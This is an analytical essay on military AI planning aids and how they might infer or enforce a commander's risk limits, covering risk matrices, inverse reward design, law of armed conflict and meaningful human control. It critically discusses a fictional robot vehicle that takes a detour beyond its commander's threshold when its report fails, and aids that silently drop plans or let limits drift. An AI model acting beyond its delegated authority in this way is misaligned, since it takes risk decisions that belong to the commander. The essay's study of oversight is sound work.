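According to the U.S. Navy's *Midway's Strategic Lessons* (2013), the order left the two admirals in no doubt about how much risk was acceptable. Smith, who proposed the warship loss rates described earlier, thinks it left open the important questions of how many ships they could lose and whether the fleet could carry on with the Pacific campaign afterwards. Nimitz had three carriers against Japan's four. Taken literally, his test would have let the admirals lose all three if they had a good prospect of sinking all four.

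The Navy praises the order knowing that the Americans won, but the victory doesn't show that Spruance and Fletcher would have accepted the same level of risk. Nimitz also trusted both men and shared their profession, whereas a planning aid would have only the sentence. It could compare the damage to each side, but it would need a separate limit on total losses. That limit matters more now than in 1942 because ships take longer to replace. Smith notes that a destroyer takes four years from laying the keel to commissioning, and a new aircraft carrier takes eight.

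Smith finds Nimitz's order more precise than the example in the Navy's current planning manual, in which a fictional commander "accepts risk to force" on selected sea routes into the area of operations without saying how much. Smith would have the commander specify a moderate level of acceptable risk on those routes. "Moderate" would mean very little to planners by itself, but they could use Smith's table to work out when reinforcements must arrive and how reliable their intelligence about the enemy's position has to be.

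U.S. joint planning doctrine from 2017, which Smith quotes, warns that identifying a risk as "high" does not support a decision, and it calls for "discrete, concrete terms". Yet commanders can easily leave risk out of their guidance. NATO's planning doctrine, *AJP-5*, lists twelve things that a commander's initial planning guidance should cover, including the legal framework and key timings. A risk limit is not on the list, though a commander could put one under "limitations".

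### Words and grids

People attach very different probabilities to the same phrase. In 1951 CIA analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In a 1977 experiment, Scott Barclay and colleagues gave 23 NATO officers sentences that differed only in the phrase for probability, and the officers' readings of a single phrase often differed by tens of percentage points.

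Publishing a definition helps less than putting the number beside the word. David Budescu and colleagues tested this in 24 countries in 2014, using the UN climate panel's terms. Readers tended to place "very likely", which the panel defines as above 90%, too close to the middle of the probability scale. Their interpretations were closer to the panel's definition when the range appeared in the sentence itself. These studies are about probability, and there seems to be no equivalent experiment on what officers take "moderate acceptable risk" to mean. Misunderstanding could well be worse for that phrase, since it also covers how much loss to accept and for what gain.

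Grids like the Army's, known as risk matrices, combine a word for probability with a word for severity. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that they can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, which uses an older U.S. military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks are frequent enough for the top probability grade. The one-ounce leak is rated Medium because it counts as negligible, and the ten-pound leak is rated High because it counts as more severe. But the first machine leaks 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second.

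The comparison assumes that only the total matters. If ten pounds at once would poison a stream that could absorb the small leaks, High may be the right rating. Commanders face the same question when they compare steadily losing single soldiers with losing a whole platoon at once, and they cannot record their answer in a grid.

The Army's grid can produce a similar error. It rates a hazard extremely high if it is "likely" to kill one soldier, which means a probability of one in 1,000 per exposure. The Army defines "occasional" only in words, but suppose it means one in 2,000. An ambush that would kill 30 soldiers, at that probability, rates only high, because the grid counts one death as catastrophic and gives 30 deaths the same severity. Yet the ambush causes 0.015 expected deaths per exposure, compared with 0.001 for the first hazard.

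Cox also found a case in which a grid does worse than guessing. Frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, the grid divides each scale at 0.5, and risk is their product. A hazard that is low on both scales rates Low, and one that is high on only one scale rates Medium. Worse events are rarer, and the two numbers always add up to 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 rates Medium and has a risk of 0.09, while one with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 rates Low and has a risk of 0.14. In this case, every Medium hazard has a lower risk than every Low one.

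Severe events are usually rarer, so Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the problem in real data. They graded twelve infections that blood transfusions could transmit in Canada. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), but the grid never put an infection in a higher category than a more dangerous one. Such errors appeared only when the researchers added four hypothetical hazards with the same pattern. The real data did confirm another of Cox's complaints, because risks in the Low category differed by a factor of 1,000. The grid rated all twelve infections low or medium, so the test could not show how well it separates the highest levels, which are the ones a commander has to argue about.

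Vatanpour and colleagues advise keeping risk matrices but using them to inform decisions rather than drive them. For a planning aid, that means storing the probability and the expected loss whenever the staff has them, not just the rating. Converting ratings to numbers afterwards does not recover the lost information, and the choice of numbers can change which hazard looks worse. Krisper lists several ways that people number five grades, including 1 to 5 and the doubling series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Suppose one hazard has the highest grade for probability and the lowest for severity, while another has the middle grade for probability and the second-lowest for severity. Multiplying probability by severity on the 1-to-5 scale gives 5 and 6, so the second hazard looks worse. On the doubling scale the products are 16 and 8, so the first looks worse.

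### Where numerical limits fail

Krisper would replace the grid with a fully quantitative method. Analysts estimate a range for each input, simulate many outcomes, and plot the chance of losing at least that much for each possible loss. A commander can state a limit in the same form, such as at most a 20% chance of losing one or more vehicles, 5% of losing three or more, and 1% of losing six or more. Stating the limit this way removes the ambiguity of "10%" alone and lets the commander treat a disaster differently from a series of small losses.

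Checking a plan against a limit in this form still depends on estimates of the risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that data about combat are scarce, which restricts how well AI can predict its outcomes. If the staff puts the chance of losing a bomber at 9% but thinks it could be anywhere from 4% to 20%, the plan meets a 10% limit on the best estimate but not on the most pessimistic one, so the commander has to specify which kind of estimate the limit applies to. Software can hide this uncertainty by adding decimal places to the estimate.

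Errors in risk estimates are more dangerous when software drafts many plans. Suppose every plan for a mission carries a 12% risk, and the estimates scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of three percentage points. About one plan in four will appear to meet a 10% limit. If the errors are independent, a staff that drafts ten plans has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that appears to meet the limit, although none does. An aid that drafts hundreds will find many. Errors with a common cause, such as a wrong figure for the range of the enemy's missiles, would affect all the plans together, so drafting more plans would change the chance of a false pass less. A headquarters can reduce the problem by having someone estimate the chosen plan's risk again without seeing the first result.

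A limit can also become an allowance. If software discards every plan with more than a 10% risk of losing the bomber and ranks the rest by chance of success, it will rank a plan with 81% success and a 9.8% risk above one with 80% success and a 2% risk, which few commanders would want. Human staffs have a clear incentive to use up a limit in the same way, but no one seems to have measured how often they do.

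A stated limit may also not suit situations that its author did not foresee. In Smith's example, warships can stay within range of enemy missiles at moderate risk as long as their defences work. Once they have fired their defensive weapons, the same position carries a higher risk, and the commander must withdraw them, reinforce them or raise the limit. Smith expects some officers to object that a table of risk levels restricts their judgement. Smith replies that the table is a guide to discussion, not a procedure they must follow, but it becomes a procedure if a programmer turns it into a filter.

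### Asking the commander

A commander who cannot state an acceptable risk as a number can usually choose between two plans. Suppose plan A has a 60% chance of success and a 5% chance of losing the bomber, and plan B has an 80% chance of success. The staff raises B's chance of loss until the commander can't decide between them. If the commander reaches that point at 12%, they would accept up to 7 percentage points more risk of losing the bomber for a 20-point higher chance of success. This trade-off may be different for a more valuable target, so the staff should try a second pair of plans. The staff should also offer the option of calling off the mission, because the commander may prefer B to A but find both unacceptable.

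In a test scenario, the commander reviews a whole plan, including its crews, weather, civilians and likely losses, and says whether they would approve it. Test scenarios take longer, but they can reveal factors nobody thought to list. For example, the commander may reject a plan well inside the limit because the crew has not slept for two days. The answers are still hypothetical. Such answers predicted some of what the military medics did in virtual reality, but the medics were deciding whom to treat, not whom to risk.

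A third approach is to weight each criterion by how much it matters. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) reviews several versions. In one, the commander compares the criteria two at a time, and software turns the answers into weights. The comparisons can expose inconsistency. If success matters twice as much as losses, and losses three times as much as speed, success should matter six times as much as speed. A commander who rates success and speed about equally needs to reconsider the answers before anyone uses the weights.

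Weights also mean little unless the range of outcomes is stated. "Losses matter twice as much as speed" is one judgement if the plans differ by two vehicles and ten hours, and a very different one if they differ by a hundred vehicles and ten minutes. It is better to ask the commander whether they would rather save the two vehicles or the ten hours.

Staff can ask the commander about acceptable risk before they draft plans, ask afterwards, or alternate between drafting and asking. Asking first gives planners a limit to work to, but the commander has to imagine the options. Asking afterwards makes the options concrete, but when there are many criteria, staff can end up with far too many plans that are each best at something. Alternating avoids both problems but takes the most of the commander's time.

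### Weights with no commander in the room

A headquarters may want to simulate thousands of battles, each containing choices with ethical consequences, and no commander could rule on all of them. For this case, Akay and colleagues propose that people design and approve the ethical measures before the simulations and choose the final plan afterwards. Between those steps, the software itself sets each measure's weight, based on how much the measure varies across the simulations.

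The reasoning is that a measure that hardly changes can't help anyone choose. The paper's example is casualties, which should get less weight if they stay high in every scenario. This makes sense for ranking plans, because if every plan would kill 40 people, the death toll gives no reason to prefer one. But it might be an excellent reason to reject them all, and that requires a limit, because no set of weights can rule out every plan.

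Akay and colleagues tried three formulas on invented data about an autonomous weapon in two scenarios. Higher scores are better. The first scenario averaged 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and the second averaged 8 for force protection and 10 for proportionality.

| How the software sets the weights | Force protection | Proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
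| How evenly variation is spread across the scenarios | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| How far variation departs from an expert's expectation | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| How a measure's spread differs from the other's | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

Scenario 1 comes first whenever force protection has more than about 46% of the weight, so the choice of formula decides the ranking. Akay and colleagues conclude that human judgement is important, and only the second formula includes it. But their expert did not rate the importance of proportionality. The expert estimated that variation in proportionality would divide between the scenarios as 10% and 90%, while the simulation gave 20% and 80%. The formula gave proportionality 93% of the weight because these figures differed, and would have given it none if they had matched exactly.

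The first formula is flawed in a different way because it gives the most weight to measures that vary by similar amounts under every option, which Akay and colleagues argue should not get a high weight. They also assume that the decision-maker's values are already built into the scale of each measure, so people must still do the hardest part, which is building them in. The method may be useful for searching simulations for difficult cases, but it does not supply a commander's priorities.

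### Treating an instruction as evidence

Two ideas from AI research offer a more promising way to handle gaps in what a commander has stated. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the first in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Ordinary software takes the goal it receives literally. Theirs treats the goal as evidence of what the author wanted, given the situations the author had in mind:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto P(\tilde{w} \mid w, \tilde{M})\,P(w)$$

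Here *w̃* is the stated set of priorities, *M̃* is the set of situations the author was thinking of, and *w* is what the author really cares about. The software considers many candidates for *w* and favours those for which the stated priorities would have produced good results in *M̃*.

Suppose a staff writes a scoring rule for missions over open sea, with points for targets and penalties for lost aircraft. It has no penalty for civilian deaths because there are no civilians there. Applying the rule literally would mean a penalty of zero, but the omission isn't evidence of the true penalty, since any penalty would have led to the same plans at sea. Now the aid has to plan a mission near a coast. A route over a town scores 8 on the stated rule and would kill an expected two residents, while a longer route scores 6 and would kill nobody. If the true penalty per death might be 0, 5 or 50 points,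 the town route could be worth 8, −2 or −92. A cautious aid would take the longer route or ask.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds, which are far simpler than a war plan. The designer had thought about grass and dirt paths but not lava, and the cautious software avoided the lava when it appeared. A planning aid must also detect what is new, since it can't account for residents its map doesn't show. Nearly every real mission is new in some respect, and an aid that treated every difference as a reason for caution would be useless, so someone has to specify which differences matter.

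The second idea is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and a machine work towards the person's goal, but only the person knows what the goal is. The machine therefore gains from watching and asking. Let *U* be how much better it is to fly a mission than to cancel it, by the commander's own standards. If the commander always answers correctly, the value of asking first is

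$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

Suppose the aid estimates a 70% chance that the mission is worth 4 points to the commander and a 30% chance that it is worth −6. Flying without asking is worth 1 point on average. Asking first is worth 2.8, because the commander cancels the mission if it is worth −6. Asking therefore gains 1.8 points, and still gains 1.34 if the commander gives the wrong answer one time in ten.

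Asking adds almost nothing when the aid is confident. At 99% certainty that the mission is worth 4 points, the gain is only 0.06, and an aid that weighed this against the commander's time would not ask. This is a serious weakness for software that learns from old files, because a large record read with the wrong assumptions produces a wrong estimate with little uncertainty, so the aid would stop asking when it most needed to. The person at the keyboard is also usually a staff planner, whose answers are again guesses about the commander.

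### A stated limit with learning beneath it

In a design that combines these ideas, the commander first states a limit for each kind of loss, and the aid removes every plan that exceeds any of them. The aid then ranks the remaining plans using a trade-off learned from the commander's past choices.

Suppose the limit on losing the bomber is 10%.

| Plan | Chance of success | Chance of losing the bomber | Score if a point of loss cancels a point of success |
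|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 14% | Removed |
| B | 80% | 9% | 71 |
| C | 78% | 3% | 75 |
| D | 60% | 1% | 59 |

The aid recommends C. If it had wrongly learned that the commander counts losses at only a fifth of that weight, it would recommend B, which is worse but still within what the commander has called tolerable. The limit therefore keeps a bad inference from leading to an intolerable recommendation, provided the estimates of loss are right. The arrangement also suits the available data, because files contain few refusals but every briefing on courses of action records a choice among plans, most of which were probably within the limit. Deliberately weak options in those briefings would still distort the ranking.

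Plan A should stay visible in a list of removed plans, with the reason it was removed. If the limit removes every plan, the aid should report that and not relax the limit without telling the commander. The commander can then raise the limit, find more forces or cancel the mission.

The aid next asks a few questions, focusing on cases where the record supports two explanations that lead to different plans today. Seymour's two reasons for a "low" limit, for example, lead to different plans only when an unusually valuable target appears, so the aid can wait until then to ask whether the commander would accept more risk. Published tests of this kind of questioning used simulations or civilian decisions, so how much it would save in a headquarters is unknown.

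The aid can also warn the staff when a plan departs from the stated limit or from past practice, and each kind of departure calls for a different response.

| | Similar to past approvals | Unlike past approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Within the stated limit | No warning | Permitted but unusual: a planner checks why |
| Above the stated limit | The limit may be out of date, or the staff may have been ignoring it: the commander decides | The plan goes to whoever may accept the risk |

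Past approvals never excuse a plan that exceeds the commander's written limit. But the software should report repeated approvals of such plans, because either the written limit or the practice is wrong. It should also limit how often it warns that a plan departs from past practice. Suppose the commander would refuse five plans in a hundred, and the software flags four of those along with a tenth of the other 95. Only four of about fourteen warnings would then be correct, and a tired staff may soon dismiss them all without reading them.

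Finally, the aid reads its understanding back to the commander. Armies already do this with back-briefs, in which subordinates explain to the commander how they intend to carry out the mission, so that the commander can correct a misunderstanding before it causes harm. The frequent mismatches in Shattuck's experiment suggest that this is worth the time.

The read-back should state consequences, such as "Until Friday, you accept up to a 10% chance of losing the bomber for this target, and no plan may risk the tanker." Merely repeating "moderate risk" would not test whether the aid had understood the commander. The read-back could also include two plans, one just inside the limit and one just outside. The commander should accept or reject each plan before seeing the aid's answer, since it is easy to approve an answer already on the screen. If the commander's decisions differ from the aid's,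 the staff has found an error in the limit, the estimates or the learned trade-off.

The confirmed limit then needs an end date and a list of events that cancel it sooner, such as the loss of a second bomber or the arrival of replacements. CSET recommends preparing forces to adapt software settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. The list could use the format of NATO's decision support matrix, a table showing which information would require which decision from the commander. NATO planners also identify triggers for each risk when they develop courses of action, and the same triggers could cancel a limit.

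No published trial seems to have tested this whole design with commanders, and the support for its parts is uneven. The mathematics of asking is sound under its assumptions, militaries have long used the back-brief, and the cyber-defence simulations described earlier give some reason to keep priorities outside the trained model. Expiry is the least tested part, and it could cause trouble if a limit lapses while the headquarters has lost contact with its commander. The aid should then neither treat the limit as current nor block every plan. The commander can settle this in advance by naming a deputy who may renew the limit and setting a lower one to use until someone renews it.

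## Do law and meaningful human control require the commander to set the limit?

The law of armed conflict requires people to make certain judgements before an attack, but it does not require a commander to write down a risk limit or forbid software from suggesting one. A commander who confirms a limit inferred by software has formally set it, but if nobody examined the number, perhaps nobody made the judgements the law requires.

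### Legal duties before an attack

The main legal duties are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. They bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which covers staff planners as well as the commander. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, though its military manuals contain similar duties.

Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must take feasible precautions when choosing weapons and tactics, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must not launch an attack if the expected harm would be excessive. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Forces must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

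None of these duties sets a limit on the attacker's own losses. A commander may lawfully accept a 2% or a 40% chance of losing the bomber, and the treaty has no rule on whether the commander, a manual or a planning aid sets that figure.

Civilian harm is different, because no general figure can replace a judgement about the particular attack. A strike expected to kill five civilians might be lawful against an army headquarters but unlawful against a single supply truck. A limit of five deaths can rule plans out, whoever sets it, but someone must still weigh the expected harm of each remaining plan against its expected military advantage.

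Courts judge that decision by the standard of a reasonable commander. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied this standard in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

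By this standard, an accurate inference can still be useless as a legal guide. If a commander has approved excessive harm for years, an aid that learns the commander's tolerance perfectly will recommend more unlawful strikes. The standard also covers how the commander uses the aid. A commander who knows that it learned from strikes conducted under older, looser rules would find it hard to defend relying on its limit without checking that limit.

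Even a limit on bomber losses can affect civilians. Suppose a crew can attack in two ways.

| Approach | Chance of losing the bomber | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Low, with a clear view of the target | 8% | 1 |
| High, out of range of most missiles | 1% | 4 |

An aid that has inferred a 5% limit discards the low approach, so the planner sees only the high one. But if flying low is a feasible precaution, Article 57 requires it. Lawyers disagree about how much extra danger attackers must accept to protect civilians. During the 1999 Kosovo campaign, NATO aircraft flew above 15,000 feet part of the time to avoid air defences. A committee reviewing the campaign for the tribunal's prosecutor found that flying that high was not inherently unlawful, but that commanders still had to take practicable measures to distinguish military targets from civilians. Whoever sets the 5% limit is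 partly deciding how to divide the danger between the crew and the people below, so that person needs to see both rows of the table.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023.

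The word "appropriate" is flexible. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the U.S. government explained that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation, and that human judgement does not require manual control of a weapon but can consist of decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. A commander who states a limit before a mission has made one of those decisions, and arguably so has one who studies a figure from software and adopts it. A weapon that inferred its own limit from old missions and applied it without telling anyone would be much harder to defend.

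The 2023 version appears to have still been in force in the spring of 2026, since *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cited it in May as the national policy on human oversight of force. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the Pentagon's definitions because "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning. That month, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but the panel's approval does not make them law.

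The directive covers weapon systems, so it doesn't cover software that only drafts plans. The U.S. Army's risk doctrine, described in the first section, more directly reserves these decisions for the responsible commander. But the Army could change its own doctrine, unlike the law of armed conflict.

### Four accounts of human control

Article 36, a British advocacy group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It argued that a machine should never apply force without human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not really have control. In a 2016 paper, the group wrote that control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and a user with accurate information about the intended result, the technology and the surroundings. It also requires that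 people can judge and intervene in time, and that someone is accountable.

A commander who clicks "accept" beside "inferred limit: 11.7%" could be in much the same position as the person at the button. The figure came from the invented record of five missions and depended on the analyst's assumption about noise. By Article 36's criteria, the commander would need to know about that dependence before accepting the figure.

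In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract account based on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. Their first condition, tracking, is that a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Their second, tracing, is that at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects. Neither condition requires someone to be ready to switch the system off, so a system can meet both while it runs unattended. Tracing can also fail when a supervisor is able to switch the system off but doesn't understand it.

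Merel Ekelhof, a lawyer who studied how militaries choose and attack targets, argued that the whole organisation exercises human control. A pilot who releases a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the target. Other people chose the objective, checked the intelligence, estimated the civilian harm and matched the weapon to the building, sometimes days earlier. An observer who looked only at the pilot would wrongly conclude that humans had very little control over the strike.

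Ekelhof's account suits planning aids best, because they are used in those earlier steps. It does not require the commander to choose every figure personally. But if software takes over the estimate, the weapon choice and the risk limit, several people who used to question the plan may no longer be involved. Those who remain may each assume that someone else checked it.

In the newest account, *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing direct human control with command. They argue that direct control works against the purpose of autonomous machines and fails when an enemy jams communications. Commanders would instead treat machines somewhat like subordinate officers, stating the intent, setting the risk threshold and leaving the execution to the machine. Kate Devitt introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a different proposal, in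 which people approve well-defined actions for a machine in advance, much as patients write directives about future medical care.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes and asks about the commander's appetite for risk. The commander picks the middle one, puts concealment ahead of speed, and orders the vehicle to send a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle later slows down on its own authority to raise less dust, which adds 2% to 3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander hears about it partway through and approves.

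The stated threshold is useful because it tells the vehicle which changes are small enough to make alone, but it is ambiguous. The order only requires the vehicle to notify the commander, yet Hepworth and colleagues treat the 5% as a limit on the vehicle's authority and describe the detour as exceeding the commander's risk threshold. The late approval is also a weak safeguard, because if the soldier had died on the detour, the commander could not have withdrawn a risk the vehicle had already taken.

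The paper lists "risk acceptance" among the principles of command that machines can meet, because a machine can quantify a risk and choose a course of action. This conflates calculating a risk with having the authority to accept it. The vehicle can calculate that the detour adds 7%, but its authority to impose that delay on a wounded soldier comes from the commander. The paper's principle that the commander keeps ultimate authority over the mission reflects this distinction better than its list does. The story is an illustration, and no one has tested the approach with real commanders and vehicles.

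### What carries over from autonomous weapons

Most writing on meaningful human control concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. The fear that an unsupervised drone will mistake a school bus for an army lorry applies poorly to a planning aid, because the aid produces a document that people may have hours or days to reject.

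Other problems are at least as serious for planning aids. Wood and colleagues list several for decision-support software, including the way its framing of options influences people, and people's biases towards trusting a machine and towards acting when they could wait. A planning aid can also hide options. An officer who can stop an attack shown on the screen still can't consider a safer route that the software has already removed. A bad limit in a planning aid can also affect every plan that a headquarters writes, whereas a fault in one drone may endanger only one place.

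A planning aid's output can also end up in an autonomous weapon. If the aid infers a limit of five civilian deaths and the staff copies it into an autonomous drone's instructions, the aid's guess about the commander now constrains the drone. Directive 3000.09 would then apply to the drone, and a reviewer would have good reason to ask where the limit came from.

### Following reasons and exercising authority

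The best argument for inference comes from the tracking condition, which requires the system to respond to the commander's reasons. Suppose a commander sets a 10% limit on the chance of losing a bomber, with ordinary targets in mind. The staff later finds a missile that the enemy is about to fire at a city. The commander would accept a 30% chance of losing the bomber to destroy it, but the software has already discarded every plan above 10%. An aid that had learned why the commander chose 10% would have kept those plans.

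This argument works only if the software learns reasons, but commanders with different reasons can make identical choices, as in the earlier example of the replacement bombers. Software trained on those choices might track the wrong reasons. The tracking condition also concerns relevant moral reasons, and a record contains many influences that nobody should copy, such as exhaustion or fear of looking timid in front of a superior. A person has to sort the reasons worth following from the rest. Until someone can show that the software tracks the right reasons, the staff could get much of the benefit by asking the commander on Thursday.

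The main argument against inference is that a prediction does not carry the commander's authority. By accepting a risk, a commander changes what subordinates may do. However accurately a bank's software predicts that the manager will approve a loan, the customer cannot spend the money until the manager approves it. The bank's staff may still use the prediction to prepare the paperwork, and planners can likewise use an inferred limit to decide which plans to develop first.

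Medicine has a partial counterexample. When an unconscious patient needs treatment and has left no instructions, doctors often ask what the patient would have wanted, and their answer can properly guide the decision. But the law or the hospital's rules determine who may act on it, usually a relative or a doctor. A headquarters that has lost contact with its commander could use an inferred limit in the same way, as advice to the deputy who has taken over.

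Commanders delegate all the time, so a defender of inference might argue that they could let the aid set the risk limit. Ordering the staff to plan within whatever limit the aid infers would be an act of authority. But it would come close to accepting any level of risk, because the commander would not know how much risk they had accepted, and the limit could change with every software update. Commanders also cannot delegate authority they lack, so an inferred limit gives nobody the right to exceed a cap set by higher headquarters.

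The second difficulty is responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues rightly argue that a chain of responsibility always exists, because people decide to build and deploy these systems, but that chain may include nobody who made the decision in question. Suppose an aid infers a 15% risk limit and a crew dies on a mission with a 14% risk. Planners supplied the past decisions, a developer chose the noise model, a staff officer loaded the files and the commander approved a plan marked "within limits". Although they all contributed to the limit, none of them decided that it should be 15%.

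By contrast, when people set the threshold themselves, investigators can ask who set it and why. Israel's use of Lavender, a system that searches databases of suspected combatants, may be an example. Critics have accused Israeli forces of approving its targets within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports about this were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had accepted. Even if this account is right, that level may have been indefensible.

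The gap could matter in a criminal trial. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to intentionally launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. If everyone relied on the aid's approval and no one looked at the estimate, prosecutors would struggle to prove that anyone knew. The state would still be responsible for what its forces did.

The third worry is that past practice can become a rule that no one chose. For example, an aid might set its limit at 1.1 times the risk of the riskiest plan the commander has approved. Suppose the limit starts at 10%, planners use all of it, and a busy commander approves each plan because the aid has marked it acceptable. The limit then rises to 11%, then 12.1%, and after eight rounds it has more than doubled, to about 21%, without anyone proposing that increase.

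Organisations can drift like this without software. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA's managers came to accept damage to the space shuttle's booster seals as normal because earlier flights had survived it, until the *Challenger* broke up in 1986. A written limit does not prevent such drift, since commanders can ignore it or keep raising it. But to raise it, someone must write down a new number, which gives others a chance to object.

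### When the commander adopts the inferred limit

A good reply to all three objections is that the aid can propose a limit, which the commander then reviews, changes if necessary and signs. The commander has then exercised authority, investigators know whom to ask, and the old practice has become a rule that somebody chose. Commanders already sign orders that their staff drafted, and nobody thinks this makes the orders less binding. If this reply works, law and human control require the commander to adopt the limit, but the aid can propose it.

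Whether it works depends on how carefully people review software's output. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran a related test with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The members of the public were all 25 or younger and had some university education.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. After answering, they usually received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

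The main results cover the easier rounds, in which participants could see everything they needed to check the answer. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and civilians an estimated 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made little difference to them whether the adviser was human.

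These results suggest that future officers can resist bad advice, but both percentages probably understate how persuasive the AI was. The rounds counted seem to include those in which participants had already made the same mistake as the AI, and so could not switch to its answer. In practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%. If their first answers in the experiment were as accurate as in practice, cadets who started with a correct answer switched to the AI's wrong one about 11% of the time, and civilians about 35%.

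The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they followed bad advice. This figure may be too high, because the paper seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer, and so to count participants who sensibly kept their answer as rejecting the advice. The paper describes these as rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but it counts 516 of them, which is nearly all the rounds with AI advice. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be only about 524 such rounds in total.

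Rejecting good advice can still be disastrous. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew did not accept this. A commander who dismisses every inferred limit could likewise miss a warning that the staff has become reckless.

The experiment probably overstates how well a commander would review an inferred risk limit. The cadets gave an answer before they saw the AI's advice, and the right answer was visible in the picture. A commander may see the inferred limit first and has no such picture to check it against. The AI in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, whereas a planning aid would usually be right. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more errors from over-relying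 on automation when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

Cadets are not experienced commanders, and the two groups differed in nationality, sex and survey year. The researchers think military training may explain the cadets' better results but do not claim to have proved it.

Other research on the military has mostly measured attitudes. In a study by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, U.S. cadets were more willing to serve in teams where humans directed machines than in teams where machines directed humans. Kahn and colleagues describe such groups as trusting AI in theory while holding conservative views about its proper use and oversight. These opinions are reassuring, but they do not show how a tired officer would respond to a plausible number from a planning aid.

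A suggested number can also influence the answer of someone who has none in mind. In an experiment Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median guess was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. That 20-point difference was 36% of the gap between the wheel's two numbers, which were irrelevant to the question. If commanders reacted as strongly to limits of 5% and 15% inferred by an AI, the limits they signed would differ by 3.6 percentage points. The effect could be smaller for an officer who knows the mission well, or larger because the number is supposed to be the officer's own.

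That last possibility is a problem for software designed to resemble its user. The military medics and civilians described in the fifth section trusted systems more when the systems' decisions matched their own. A commander might therefore examine an aid's limit least carefully when the aid has usually agreed with them, even if the limit is wrong this time.

A headquarters could measure this in exercises by occasionally showing commanders a false "inferred" limit and counting how many adopt it. If ten commanders each saw three false limits and adopted none, the true adoption rate could still be almost 10%, assuming the 30 trials were independent. That would be a modest basis for trusting the review, but more than any published study offers on risk limits. The staff would have to tell the commanders afterwards and make sure that no false limit reached a real plan.

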